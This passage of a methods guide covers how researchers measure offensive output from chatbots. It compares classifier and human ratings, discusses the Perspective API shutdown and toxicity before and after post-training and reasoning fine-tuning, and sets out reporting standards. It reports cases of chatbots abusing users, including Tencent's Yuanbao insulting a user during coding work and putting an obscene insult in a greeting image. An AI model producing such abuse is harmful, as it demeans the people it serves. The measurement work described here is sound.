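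Deng and colleagues also asked people to judge replies to 100 COLD prompts, half of them offensive:

| Model | Offensive overall, by classifier | Offensive overall, by readers | After inoffensive prompts, by classifier | After inoffensive prompts, by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Generate | 32.1% | 31% | 21.0% | 28% |
| CPM-Generate, distilled | 22.8% | 23% | 11.9% | 22% |
| CDialGPT-Base | 12.8% | 15% | 5.3% | 6% |
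| CDialGPT-Large | 12.8% | 20% | 5.4% | 14% |
| EVA | 10.8% | 11% | 3.2% | 6% |

The overall rates from the human readers and the classifier are close, except for CDialGPT-Large. For every model, readers marked a higher share of the replies to inoffensive prompts as offensive than the classifier did. But the human test is small. The 14% for CDialGPT-Large is 7 replies out of 50, and at the classifier's rate it would be about 3. The classifier was also run on replies to a much larger set of prompts. Even where the rates are similar, the two methods may flag different replies.

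The classifier's error rates on COLD comments can't be used to correct these figures. It wrongly flagged 21% of inoffensive comments but flagged only 5.4% of CDialGPT-Large's replies to inoffensive prompts, so its false alarm rate on these shorter replies must be much lower. To find the real rate of offensive replies, people would have to label samples of both flagged and unflagged replies without knowing which model wrote them.

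Researchers should also keep the replies themselves, because a scoring tool may disappear. Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective API, will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and warns that researchers have come to depend on a single proprietary tool. Once it closes, nobody will be able to score new models in exactly the same way as those in older studies, but saved replies would let researchers score the old models again with a new tool.

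### Near-zero counts in current models

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave seven open models toxic and non-toxic prompts. They scored the outputs with Perspective API. For two of the base models, they also tested an "Instruct" version that had been through post-training:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
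| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |

These "toxicity probabilities" are probably the percentages of prompts that drew toxic text. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average scores, but the average for Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts would then be higher than the expected maximum score they report, 0.84, which is impossible. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for the best models of late 2026.

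The comparison still shows that a test with only ordinary prompts can miss toxic output. Post-training lowered Llama's rate of toxic text on non-toxic prompts to 2.6%, but the rate on toxic prompts was still 63%. In one example, a model completed an obscene insult from the prompt and then added that it couldn't engage with that kind of language.

A low count can also hide the effect of the training data. If two finished chatbots both write no listed words in 1,000 polite conversations, the ratio of their counts is undefined, even if one was trained on much ruder data. A difference might still appear with rude prompts or in the base models.

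Later training can raise the rate again. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary instruction-following models with versions trained to reason step by step. On 1,200 toxic prompts, the average toxicity score of the final answers rose from 17.7 to 41.9 out of 100 after fine-tuning on written reasoning. It was 31.4 after reinforcement learning. When the system prompt forbade toxic content, the fine-tuned models still scored 40.9, compared with 13.5 for the ordinary ones. These are averages over several models, so a particular model could change more or less. A developer who adds reasoning to a chatbot can't assume that the old test result still holds.

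Ordinary prompts sometimes draw abuse from current chatbots. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) notes that the vast majority of prompts in a standard test set are unlikely to draw toxic replies from current models, but some still do. In January 2026, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao insulted a user twice within two hours during coding work. The user said the requests contained no prohibited or sensitive language, and Tencent blamed "a low-probability anomaly", as The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports. The replies included "get lost" and "can't you fix it yourself?", according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). The second reply is rude but contains no word likely to be on a word list.

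In February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting image and tried several times to change it. The chatbot then replaced the greeting with an obscene insult about his mother. Tencent attributed this to abnormal outputs in multi-turn conversations, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). A test with one prompt and one reply could not have found this fault. A word list applied only to the chat text would also miss an insult drawn inside an image.

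Detecting rare faults requires very large samples. If a word list flags none of 1,000 independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would produce no flagged replies in about 5% of such tests. When no replies are flagged, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of replies. A fault that affects one reply in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but it would appear about 100 times a day in a service that sends ten million replies daily.

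### What to report with the count

A report of listed words in model outputs should state:

- which models the researchers tested, at what stage of training, and how many seeds they trained
- where the prompts came from, how many were offensive, and how many turns each conversation had
- the decoding settings, any system prompt, and any filter that blocked or changed replies
- the number of replies from each model, their average length, and how the count treats irrelevant replies and refusals
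- the word list and matching rule, and whether anyone used the list to clean the training data
- the number of flagged replies and hits in each category, with an interval for any ratio
- the results from a second list, a classifier and human readers who saw the prompts
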